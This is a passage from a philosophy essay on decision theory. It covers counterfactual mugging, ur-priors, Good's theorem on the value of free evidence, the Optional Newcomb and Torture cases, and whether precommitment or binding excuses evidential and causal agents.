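The evidential agent can favour signing even when she has some evidence about the coin. If a hint has raised her probability of tails to p, signing is worth (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100. That comes to $1 when she is 99% sure of tails, and falls below zero just above that. A policy-first agent pays even when she is certain of tails.

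This is a harder case for the policy-first view than the transparent boxes. An agent who leaves the visible $1,000 still gets $1 million, while one who pays the mugger loses $100. Her policy would have made her money only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it didn't.

The same structure can arise without an infallible predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Suppose Bob knows how she plays, and she loses $100 times the square of his probability that her card is high. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses $25 every time. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $100 on high cards and $50 per game on average.

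Keeping quiet is therefore the better policy. But when Alice holds a low card, keeping quiet costs her $25, and it saves her money only when she holds a high one. Many people would accept this loss to keep a secret. A defender of the policy-first view can say that paying the mugger is no different, though in a real card game Alice would also be thinking about the next round.

### How far back the plan should go

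Nesov's figure of $4,950 is what paying is worth to someone who knows the rules of the game but not how the coin landed. The agent was never in that position, because she learned about the game and the result together. To get the figure, she has to ignore the result but still use what she knows about the predictor. The policy-first theorist needs to explain why she should ignore the result and nothing else.

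Meacham considers three ways of choosing the initial probabilities. One is to use the first probabilities the agent ever had. He finds this arbitrary, since it is unclear why her first opinions should matter more than her last. Using them also makes her choice depend on odd facts about her history. Suppose two people face the mugger with the same beliefs and values, but one of them happened to be born certain that this coin would land tails. Her first probability for heads was zero, so under the theory she should refuse, while the other person should pay.

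Meacham discusses a similar case, in which an evidential agent's initial probabilities already include the contents of the transparent boxes. She takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. Meacham doesn't count this against evidential decision theory, because she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. Her doing badly is no surprise if her initial probabilities conflict with what she knows about the predictor's chance of success.

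Meacham prefers the second option, which uses ur-priors, the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence. The person born certain of tails had no evidence for it, so her ur-prior gives heads some probability and she should pay like anyone else. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between people.

But an agent with no evidence doesn't know that Nesov's predictor exists either. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first one. Let m be the ur-prior probability of a world where the first predictor plays her game, and n that of a world with No-mega instead. Then:

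> Planning to pay = $4,950 × m
>
> Planning to refuse = $10,000 × n

The agent should pay only if m is more than about twice n. Meeting the first predictor doesn't help her decide, because m and n are the probabilities she should have assigned before she met anyone. Another commenter replied that a predictor one actually meets should have a much higher prior probability than an unseen one who is also watching. That may be right, but it's hard to see how to show it without using evidence about the world.

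Bad ur-priors can therefore do lasting damage. A mistaken opinion about a drug does little harm, because an agent with a good plan will stop giving the drug if the trials go badly. But suppose the agent's ur-prior makes No-mega too probable, and that No-mega rewards people who would refuse even after seeing strong evidence that he doesn't exist. She will keep refusing however much of this evidence she collects. An evidential agent would dismiss No-mega once she had enough evidence against him, though she would refuse the mugger anyway. An objective Bayesian can reply that the correct ur-prior doesn't contain this mistake, but he then has to say what the correct ur-prior is.

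The third option, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Such a subject wouldn't start out certain of tails for no reason. But we then need to say what counts as part of the agent's situation. If it includes the result of the toss, the ideal subject would refuse the mugger. If it doesn't, we must again ask which other facts to leave out.

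Meacham also offers a second formula, for agents who no longer know what their initial probabilities were or whose values have changed:

> Revised value of policy S = Σ_i Pr(i) × Σ_w Pr_i(w : S) × u(w)

Each Pr_i is a set of probabilities she might have started with, Pr(i) is her present confidence that she started with Pr_i, and u represents her present values. An adult who uses this formula doesn't have to carry out the plan that would have suited her at age four. The formula helps if she is unsure which probabilities she started with, but not if those probabilities were bad.

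### Why follow initial probabilities at all?

Meacham reports that several people have asked him why an agent should do what seemed reasonable at the start when she now knows more. He replies that the question is hard to make precise. If "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends, the questioner is assuming that Meacham's own theory, cohesive decision theory, is false. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current probabilities. If the question is why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct.

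That last answer makes the theory depend on our judgements about cases, and these don't all favour it. If one thinks the agent should leave the visible thousand, that supports the theory. But many people think she should refuse the mugger, and in a case called Bomb, some policy-first theories recommend an act that the agent knows will kill her.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a different reason for following the plan, treating the policy-first recommendations as something like cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of a rival decision theory. This may make paying the mugger seem less strange, since people often honour commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off. But Nesov's agent never made a commitment, so she would have to cooperate with a past self who had never considered the question.

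*Embedded Agency* calls updateless decision theory an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Nobody can foresee them all. Meacham's agent doesn't need to, because she can work out the relevant part of the policy when the situation arises. But she still has to estimate how possibilities she has only just thought of would have looked from an earlier standpoint.

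Cohesive decision theory also assumes that the agent will follow the policy she is evaluating. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys her local bar but thinks she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go to the bar and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Under the evidential rule she should stay at home, because that rule takes account of what she is likely to do at the bar.

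## Whether paying to stay ignorant shows a defect

Wells's evidential agent pays $2,000 to avoid looking at a light, although looking is free and leaves all her options open. Many people would think this shows a defect in her rule. An agent can use information if it helps her and ignore it if it doesn't, so she seems never to have a reason to pay to avoid it.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good made this thought precise in 1967. He proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers the expected value of an agent who maximises expected value and conditionalises on what she learns. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published a forerunner of it in 1931.

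Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on a horse. Suppose the agent thinks the horse has a 40% chance of winning, so she would decline the bet. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The horse's chance of winning is 70% if he forecasts a win and 10% if he forecasts a loss. If she listens to him, she will bet only when he forecasts a win, so listening is worth 0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) = $0.20 to her. If his tips were worthless, she would decline whatever he said and be no worse off for listening.

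For the general proof, let p range over the things she might observe, and let V(A given p) be the expected value of act A once she has observed p:

> Choosing now = the highest value, for any single act A, of Σ_p Pr(p) × V(A given p)
>
> Looking first = Σ_p Pr(p) × (the highest value, for any act A, of V(A given p))

If she chooses now, she must pick the same act whatever the observation would be, whereas if she looks first, she can pick the best act for each observation. Given the observation, that act is at least as good as the one she would have picked without looking, so the second total can't be lower than the first.

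Both lines use the same Pr(p). Ahmed and Salow state the assumption that making the observation doesn't affect any event that matters to the success of the agent's acts. This isn't enough for an evidential agent, because her acts can be evidence about events they don't affect. If her decision to look or her later choice is evidence about what she will see, the two lines may need different probabilities, and the proof fails.

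Causal agents can have a similar problem. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz points out that both theories can reject free information if the act of learning is "symptomatic", meaning that it is evidence about states of the world that it doesn't cause. Suppose a patient thinks she is 17% likely to be ill, but 80% likely given that she takes a free test and 10% likely given that she doesn't. Treatment is worth 10 to her if she is ill and −10 if she isn't. The test is too inaccurate to change her mind, so if she takes it, she will choose the treatment whatever the result. If she is a causal agent, she evaluates taking the test using her present 17%, which gives 0.17 × 10 − 0.83 × 10 = −6.6. Skipping both the test and the treatment is worth 0, so she refuses the test. But Maher shows, in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* (1990), that a causal agent who can control her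 future choices never has this reason to refuse.

### Paying not to see inside the box

Isaacs and Levinstein call the simplest evidential case Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1. The predictor reliably predicts both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. He put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take one box. She knows that she will follow the evidential rule throughout.

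If she pays, she won't know the contents, so she will take one box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 minus the fee. If she doesn't pay, she will see the contents and take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so she expects only $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to know.

Good's theorem correctly includes the $1,000 she gains by taking both boxes after she looks. But her probability that the box is full is 0.99 if she stays ignorant and takes one box and 0.01 if she looks, and this difference matters far more than the extra $1,000. A causal agent uses the same probability whether or not she looks and would take both boxes anyway, so she wouldn't pay even $1 to stay ignorant.

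The information hurts the evidential agent because of how she would respond to it. If she expected to take one box whatever she saw, looking would also be worth $990,000, and she would have no reason to pay. She pays to prevent a choice that she would favour after looking, and unless she can bind herself, staying ignorant is the only way to prevent it.

Everitt and colleagues study a similar choice in a model where an agent alternates between acting and observing. An evidential agent who makes several choices in a row has to decide which of them to treat as evidence. She can condition on her next act alone, which they call action-evidential decision theory, or on the whole policy she will follow from then on, which they call policy-evidential decision theory. The causal rule extends to sequences of choices in only one way, because a causal agent treats neither her next act nor her policy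 as evidence about facts she doesn't influence.

In their version of Newcomb's problem with looking, the box starts out equally likely to be full or empty. Looking is no evidence either way, but the later choice of boxes is. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the main policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
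| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The two versions of evidential decision theory give different expected payoffs for looking and then taking both boxes. An action-evidential agent notes that looking is no evidence about the contents, so she gives a full box a probability of one half and expects $501,000. A policy-evidential agent also takes into account that she will take both boxes, and expects $11,000. The second estimate makes better use of what she knows, because she can already foresee her choice and knows that the predictor is good at foreseeing it too.

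Both versions recommend not looking and taking one box. On the policy-evidential version, looking and taking one box is equally good, but Everitt and colleagues break the tie by requiring time consistency. A time-consistent policy prescribes, after every possible history of acts and observations, the act that is best at that point. Of the two tied policies, only the one that avoids looking meets this requirement. An agent who has looked prefers to take both boxes, so she would abandon a plan to take one. An agent who hasn't looked has learned nothing about the contents, so she still prefers to take one.

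An action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and a policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. So an evidential agent can have a reason to refuse free information even if deciding to look gives her no evidence about what she will see.

Conditioning on a whole policy can also lead an agent to refuse useful help. Everitt and colleagues extend their story about the parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If she doesn't, she may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent knows she wouldn't pet the kitten, and even before one appears, she treats this as evidence that she is healthy. In their figures, seeing the doctor is worth −4 and skipping the visit about −3.5, so she skips it. An action-evidential agent doesn't yet count her response to the kitten as evidence. For her, skipping the visit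 is worth about −4.3, so she sees the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility it gets. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look in the opaque box before choosing, they think the winning agent would take one box and not care whether she looked. None of their three rules recommends this.

### When looking first is a bad idea

Refusing free information would show that the evidential rule is defective only if rational agents never refused it. Ahmed and Salow argue that it is far from obvious that they never do. They give two counterexamples to Good's theorem that involve neither predictors nor causation.

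In one of them, the agent can glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. Her eyesight lets her rule out everything except the true position and the two next to it. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, so she becomes two thirds confident that the number is even. If the hand is at an even number, she becomes two thirds confident that the number is odd. She can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, she buys neither. If she looks, she always buys the losing bet. She knows this in advance, so she should avoid looking.

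She can't correct for the effect after looking, because she doesn't know exactly what evidence she has. If she knew that it left only 52, 53 and 54 possible, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Good's proof assumes that the possible observations exclude one another, but here they overlap. Some philosophers would describe her evidence differently, but Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude about looking first shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception.

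The other counterexample uses the Allais paradox, in which many people's preferences conflict with expected value. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes, in millions of dollars, are:

| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose that before choosing, they can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is 11 or lower, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so they can't keep both preferences. In at least one of the two choices, they will become willing to take the option they now reject. If the number is above 11, A is as good as B and C is as good as D. So by their present standards, looking has a drawback and no benefit in at least one of the choices. These preferences violate the expected value rule, but some decision theorists think they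 are rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if a closely related kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from an epistemic point of view.

The theorem can fail in a third way. *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain that she will conditionalise. If she is unsure how she will respond to evidence, rationality can require her to refuse it.

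In place of Good's advice, Ahmed and Salow recommend a principle called Conditionality, which tells an agent to make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She keeps all her earlier options, because she can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so her best option is at least as good as before. Looking at the answer is worthwhile only when it is a way to make her act depend on it.

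Neither of their counterexamples is a Newcomb case, but the distinction also applies to Optional Newcomb. Suppose a machine could read the contents of the box without showing them to the agent and then take the boxes according to her instructions. An evidential agent would have no reason to pay to avoid the machine, because she could instruct it to take one box whatever it found. If she looked for herself, she would change her mind and abandon that plan. She can therefore refuse to look and still follow Conditionality. This is a reasonable defence of her payment, though it leaves open whether she should change her mind after looking.

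### The Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein think Optional Newcomb is less troubling for the evidential rule than their own case, Torture. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they keep him in a cell for two rounds, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed.

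Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to be red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, he must also have paid after any earlier red light. In that case, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his probability of torture is lower. Under the evidential rule, he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But the coin has already landed, and paying doesn't change whether he will be tortured.

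The effect is easier to see with 1,000 prisoners in John's position, with equal numbers of heads and tails and each colour appearing exactly as often as expected:

| | Nobody pays | Everybody pays after red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red flashes seen by the 500 who face torture | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes seen by the 500 who will go free | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red flashes seen by those who face torture | 90% | 86.7% |
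| Prisoners who face torture | 500 | 500 |

If everybody pays, all the prisoners who saw red in the first round see it again in the second. If they had not paid, 90 of them would have seen green then, including 45 who face torture and 45 who will go free. Each group therefore sees 45 more red flashes. Prisoners who saw green first could not rig the light, so nothing changes for them.

The extra flashes make up a larger share of the flashes the lucky prisoners see, so each red flash is less alarming, but the same number of prisoners face torture.

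Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. The false warnings would make each warning less worrying without preventing any migraines. An evidential agent wouldn't pay for them in advance, since her risk of a migraine is the same either way. But if she received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the extra fee. John's payment gives him this kind of good news about his past choice.

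In Optional Newcomb, the agent pays to prevent a later choice that she now thinks is worse. In Torture, nothing John will do later depends on what he learns, so Conditionality can't justify his payment, which only makes a signal less reliable.

The case also avoids some of the usual defences of the evidential rule. It needs no extraordinary predictor, because John only has to predict himself, and Isaacs and Levinstein say he needn't be completely certain of his prediction. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the relevant evidence is John's choice, and noticing a desire beforehand doesn't replace that evidence. The argument from wealth now counts against the evidential rule, because payers face torture as often as non-payers and end up with less money.

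One possible reply is to require that an act still look best assuming the agent has decided to perform it. Once John assumes he has decided to pay, he already has the good news, and keeping his dollar looks better. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they object that it sometimes rules out every available act.

### Counting flashes or counting prisoners

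John doesn't know which round he is in. If he pays and this is the first round, his probability of torture is 0.9, since he hasn't yet had a chance to rig the light. If it is the second, the probability is about 0.839. His overall probability lies between these figures and depends on how likely he should think each round is, which philosophers disagree about. The argument requires only that he isn't certain he is in the first.

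A more serious objection comes from the Relevance Limiting Thesis, according to which only evidence about what the world is like, not evidence about where John is within it, should change his opinion about the coin. On this view, when John sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 1,000 prisoners, 495 who face torture and 95 who will go free see red at least once. These numbers are the same whether or not they pay, because nobody can rig the light before seeing red. John's probability of torture is therefore 495/590, or about 0.839, on either choice, so under the evidential rule he should keep his dollar.

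Isaacs and Levinstein report that most philosophers reject the thesis. One reason is that it can make obviously useful signals useless. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with two green flashes and a red one, and each red flash with one green flash and two red ones. John is then certain to see both colours at least once, so according to the thesis he learns nothing about the coin from any flash.

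They also change the original case so that it doesn't depend on whether the thesis is true. A second fair coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. Out of 2,000 prisoners who pay, 945 of the 1,000 who face torture see a dim red light at some point, compared with 145 of the 1,000 who will go free. If nobody pays, the numbers are 900 and 100. John's probability of torture is again about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't, even if he counts prisoners instead of flashes. He pays at most $2, so the evidential rule favours paying if torture is worse for him than losing about $61.

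Someone might still object to the memory erasure because forgetting is itself a failure of rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein don't accept this, but they note that the case can be rebuilt with twins who are sure they will make the same choices. These variants make it hard to dismiss the case as a puzzle about memory or about which round it is.

### What counts as acting like an ostrich?

Lewis's charge that the evidential rule commends the ostrich as rational depends on what the ostrich is supposed to be doing wrong. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like". In some of these senses every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even the evidential rule is. Ahmed prefers to reserve the term for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that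 makes everything seem fantastic.

The evidential rule doesn't recommend the pill. An agent evaluates taking it by her present probabilities, and taking a pill to cheer herself up is no evidence that the world is any better. John also uses his present probabilities when he decides to pay, so he isn't acting like an ostrich on Ahmed's definition.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that an evidential agent would refuse the pill, and they don't want to argue about the definition. They object that John pays for good news that doesn't benefit him, whatever we call it. Ahmed's distinction answers the accusation that evidential agents deceive themselves, but it doesn't explain why John should pay.

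A related case, XOR blackmail, has the same structure but uses a predictor. In the usual version, a homeowner gets a letter demanding money from an honest and accurate predictor, who sends it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay when she gets the letter. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so the evidential rule can imply that she should pay even though paying does nothing about termites. Causal and functional decision theory imply that she should refuse. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case also supports their charge, but less strongly than Torture, where the agent interferes with the signal himself and there is no exotic predictor.

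An evidential theorist could defend John's payment on the grounds that, once he has paid, he will think torture slightly less likely and so fear it less. But Isaacs and Levinstein think that benefit isn't worth buying, and John wouldn't have planned to buy it. Before the first light flashes, his probability of torture is one half whether he plans to pay or not, and a plan to pay after every red light would cost him $1.09 on average. The evidential rule recommends paying only once he has seen red.

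## Whether the power to precommit removes the problem

John would have bound himself to keep his dollar if he could have done so before the first flash. An evidential agent about to face the transparent boxes is in a similar position, because she can foresee a choice she would now like to prevent. The LessWrong participant who doubted that the theory had a bug had in mind agents who can prevent such choices by making any precommitment they like. Such agents might come to no harm by changing their minds when they learn something.

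### When each agent would sign

Suppose the predictor acts on Monday and the agent sees the transparent boxes on Tuesday. As before, he responds only to what she would do upon seeing the million, and he is right 99% of the time. A notary offers her a contract that stops her from taking the thousand if she sees the million, but leaves her free to take it if she sees an empty box. The predictor takes account of any contract she has signed and is equally good at foreseeing one she is going to sign. If she doesn't sign, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Her expected payoff is then $990,010 with the contract and $11,000 without it, the same as for the two corresponding policies.

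On Sunday, the evidential and causal agents both use these figures, because signing will influence the prediction. Either would pay up to $979,010 for the contract.

By Monday evening, the predictor has acted but the agent hasn't looked. The evidential agent's figures are the same as on Sunday, since signing is still evidence of what he predicted. The causal agent now assigns some fixed probability p to the box being full. The contract can't raise p, and it costs her $1,000 if the box is full, so signing lowers her expected payoff by p × $1,000 and she doesn't sign. The expected loss is $10 if she is 1% confident that the box is full and $990 if she is 99% confident.

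On Tuesday, both agents see the million. Signing would now cost either of them exactly $1,000, and neither signs.

| | Sunday, before the prediction | Monday evening, before looking | Tuesday, after seeing the million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal agent | Signs | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential agent | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
| Policy-first agent | Needs no contract | Needs no contract | Leaves the thousand without a contract |

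MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals and add that either type of agent would accept the chance to commit. For a causal agent, that is true only if the chance comes before the prediction. A policy-first agent who is sure that she will follow her policy wouldn't pay the notary anything, because she already behaves as the contract would make her behave. (If she is a causal policy-first agent, this assumes that her policy can influence the prediction.)

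The evidential agent is willing to sign on Monday evening only if the predictor foresaw the notary. If the notary turns up unexpectedly and the predictor considered only what she would do without a contract, he has almost certainly left the box empty. Her signature would be no evidence that he filled it, so she too would refuse to sign.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) used the value of commitment to defend standard decision theory, by which they meant causal decision theory. Their puzzles involve infinitely many choices and need no predictor. In one, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he offers them all within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. If she accepts infinitely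 many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden, and being expelled is worth −10 to her.

Eve thinks that accepting one piece has no bearing on whether she accepts the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her. If she is going to accept only finitely many others, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way, taking the piece leaves her better off by its value, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. Causal and evidential agents both do this, even if they foresee the result.

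One could respond by adding a rule about whole sequences of choices, so that Eve's pattern of choices is irrational although each choice is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this, arguing that such a rule would not motivate anyone, because people face particular decisions at particular times, and that an agent whose every choice is rational has done nothing wrong by the standards of decision theory. Their argument is also an objection to the policy-first view, which judges an act by the plan it belongs to.

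They blame Eve's misfortune on her inability to bind herself. If Satan had also let her commit irrevocably to taking the first hundred pieces and no more, she could have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in the garden. They conclude, in a passage Meacham quotes, that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne confirmed to him that this was their position. The principle needs a restriction, though. A rule could advise people to maximise expected value if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Its advice to the second group would be terrible, and nobody would excuse it because they're the only people it affects.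 Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current probabilities, her values and the acts open to her.

The evidential rule satisfies this restriction, so under the principle its results with the transparent boxes would not count against it. The principle would also answer the complaint that the rule fails Skyrms's test by not recommending itself. An evidential agent who can bind herself before looking gets everything she could expect from adopting a different rule.

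### An extra option or a strong will

An agent might be able to bind herself because she has an extra option, such as the notary's contract, or because she has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Meacham makes the extra option precise with a decision tree, which shows the choices an agent may face and where each act leads. At every choice, he adds one act for each complete strategy she could follow. That act takes her to the outcome the strategy would have led to, without any further choices.

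Arntzenius and colleagues must have extra options in mind, because willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows the evidential rule. Suppose she resolves on Monday evening to leave the thousand if she sees the million. On Tuesday, the rule requires her to take the thousand, so her resolution makes no difference unless she stops following the rule. She doesn't need willpower for plans that agree with the rule, since she would carry them out anyway.

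Willpower matters if it can be rational to act against one's present preferences for the sake of a plan. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute in this way. According to some, it is rational not to reconsider a decision; according to others, it is rational to act on the result of a beneficial way of deliberating, even if one would prefer to do something else. If any of these arguments succeeds, the agent may leave the thousand even if she has signed no contract. But that would be a reason to revise the evidential rule, under which she should take it.

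### Binding and the argument from wealth

Gibbard and Harper used the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem to answer the one-boxer who asks why two-boxers aren't rich. In that version, evidential agents usually end up much poorer than people who take one box whatever they see. Yet to an evidential theorist, it seems crazy to leave behind a thousand she can see. If she doesn't accept that these people's wealth shows they chose rationally, she shouldn't claim that wealth shows one-boxing is rational in the ordinary problem.

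The Binding Principle would undermine this reply. As Meacham explains, an evidential agent who can bind herself will do so before she looks, and will probably leave with the million. Since only evidential agents who can't bind themselves end up poor, their poverty doesn't count against the theory.

The same is true of Arntzenius's bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, which Schwarz also cites as a case where evidential agents do worse on average. Once they have heard whether they will win, evidential agents bet on the Red Sox and causal agents on the Yankees. The Yankees should win nine games out of ten, so over a ten-game series the agents can expect:

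> Causal agent, always betting on the Yankees: 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7
>
> Evidential agent, always betting on the Red Sox: 1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7

Before she hears any announcements, the evidential agent also thinks the Yankees are the better bet. She would pay up to $14 to bind herself to betting on them throughout. Earplugs would work just as well, because hearing the announcement changes her mind.

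Wells's game with the light would also stop counting against evidential decision theory. An evidential agent could bind herself to take the box for free, and would then gain $1,000 on average, as a causal agent does.

Binding also helps causal agents in many versions of Newcomb's problem, since they can sign a contract before the predictor acts. But in Meacham's case, where the predictor acts before the agent is born, a causal agent still refuses to commit and probably leaves with $1,000, even though she has been able to bind herself all her life. The Binding Principle can't excuse this result, because it also arises for agents who can bind themselves. So if the principle is true, the evidential theorist can still ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and her opponents can no longer use their two cases against her.

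Precommitting doesn't help an evidential agent either if her initial probabilities already take into account what is in the boxes. Meacham excuses her because she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. He adds that if she doesn't know the predictor's objective chance of success, anyone who argues from that chance is merely taking advantage of her ignorance.

A causal theorist may think Meacham is more generous to the evidential agent than to the causal one. The causal agent whose predictor acted before her birth never expected one-boxing to *bring about* a million either. She expects one-boxers to be richer only because their choice is evidence of a full box, and she doesn't accept that this sort of expectation should guide her. Even if Meacham's reply succeeds, it shows that an evidential agent can use binding to avoid a loss only if there was a time when she didn't yet know the relevant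 fact.

### Why a problem with binding is a different problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, although it would help both sides. He compares it to a principle about coin tosses that some causal theorists might use to deal with a case called Death in Damascus. In this case, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. He knows that weeks ago Death used a reliable prediction to write down which city he will be in tomorrow, and that he will die if Death's appointment book is right. If he follows causal decision theory, then whichever city he expects to go to, he thinks he would live longer by going to the other. As soon as he chooses one, he will think the other was better.

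This kind of instability tends to disappear if the man can let a coin choose the city for him. Meacham finds it implausible to conclude that a bad result doesn't count against causal decision theory if it arises only for people who can't randomise their choices. In the original case, the man is almost certain to die, but a coin whose fall Death can't predict puts him in a very different situation, with a 50% chance of survival. Such a coin would be good to have, as would omniscience, but we also want to know what people without these advantages should do.

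Meacham makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. In Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, the man is in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour's walk from each city and five hours before nightfall. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which would be worse than meeting Death. As a causal agent, he walks towards one city until he becomes more confident that Death will be there, then turns around, and repeats this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He wastes four hours, and he could have predicted this. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk straight there.

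According to the principle, those four hours don't count against causal decision theory. But the fact that the man would have been fine in a different situation, where he could have bound himself, doesn't justify the advice he received in this one.

Meacham accepts the weaker claim that if *no* decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding the agent, the result isn't a fault in any particular rule. This doesn't help causal or evidential theorists, because some rules do avoid these results. Cohesive decision theory, for example, allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces and gives people who face the transparent boxes a good chance of getting the million, without binding them in advance.

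I think this objection succeeds against the Binding Principle, but it doesn't establish that an evidential agent is wrong to take both transparent boxes.

An evidential theorist can still rely on the other part of the defence, that an agent who always chooses rationally can't be faulted. But the lack of a notary doesn't make it rational for her to take both boxes once she has seen the million, and if doing so is rational anyway, she needs no excuse.

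### Learning about the prediction too late

In the LessWrong exchange, one participant pointed out that the traveller in Parfit's desert can commit herself when the driver offers her a ride, so she doesn't have to do it in advance. Another replied that the driver might have some other way of telling whether she would pay, and might not explain any of this until she is in the car. By then she knows she has been lucky, so an evidential agent has no reason to commit.

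To benefit from precommitting, an evidential agent must therefore understand the problem and have a way to bind herself before she learns the crucial fact. She has no time to do this in Nesov's problem, because the mugger explains the game and announces that the coin landed tails in the same conversation.

An agent can get around this by committing herself to a whole class of cases before she meets any of them. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a million chance that she will ever be stranded in a desert with a driver who is right 99% of the time about whether she would pay him $1,000. As before, being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she is stranded, the commitment changes her prospects as follows:

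> Committed to paying: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
>
> Not committed: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The difference is $979,010, and a one in a million chance of that is worth about 98 cents. A person who had to pay a notary $50 to make the commitment wouldn't do it for desert cases alone. A program that could rewrite itself for free would have a reason to commit, as long as it didn't think the commitment was likely to do more harm in other cases.

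### What a self-modifying agent would commit to

A causal or evidential agent who could rewrite her own decision rule would still differ from one who had followed the policy-first view all along. Suppose that on Wednesday she commits to whatever policy then looks best for any problem she might face. She later meets three muggers, each of whom offers Nesov's terms and tells her that a fair coin landed tails. The cases differ in when the mugger made the forecast and whether she already knew the result on Wednesday.

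| | Causal agent who committed on Wednesday | Evidential agent who committed on Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast made on Friday, result unknown to her on Wednesday | Pays | Pays |
| Forecast made on Tuesday, result unknown to her on Wednesday | Refuses | Pays |
| Forecast made on Tuesday, result known to her on Wednesday | Refuses | Refuses |

The causal agent includes the Friday forecast in her commitment because she can still influence it. The evidential agent also includes a forecast from Tuesday if she doesn't yet know how the coin landed, assuming the mugger could foresee Wednesday's change. Neither has reason to pay a mugger whose coin she already knows landed tails. An agent who plans from her ur-prior would pay all three, if that prior makes such muggers likely enough compared with predictors who reward refusal.

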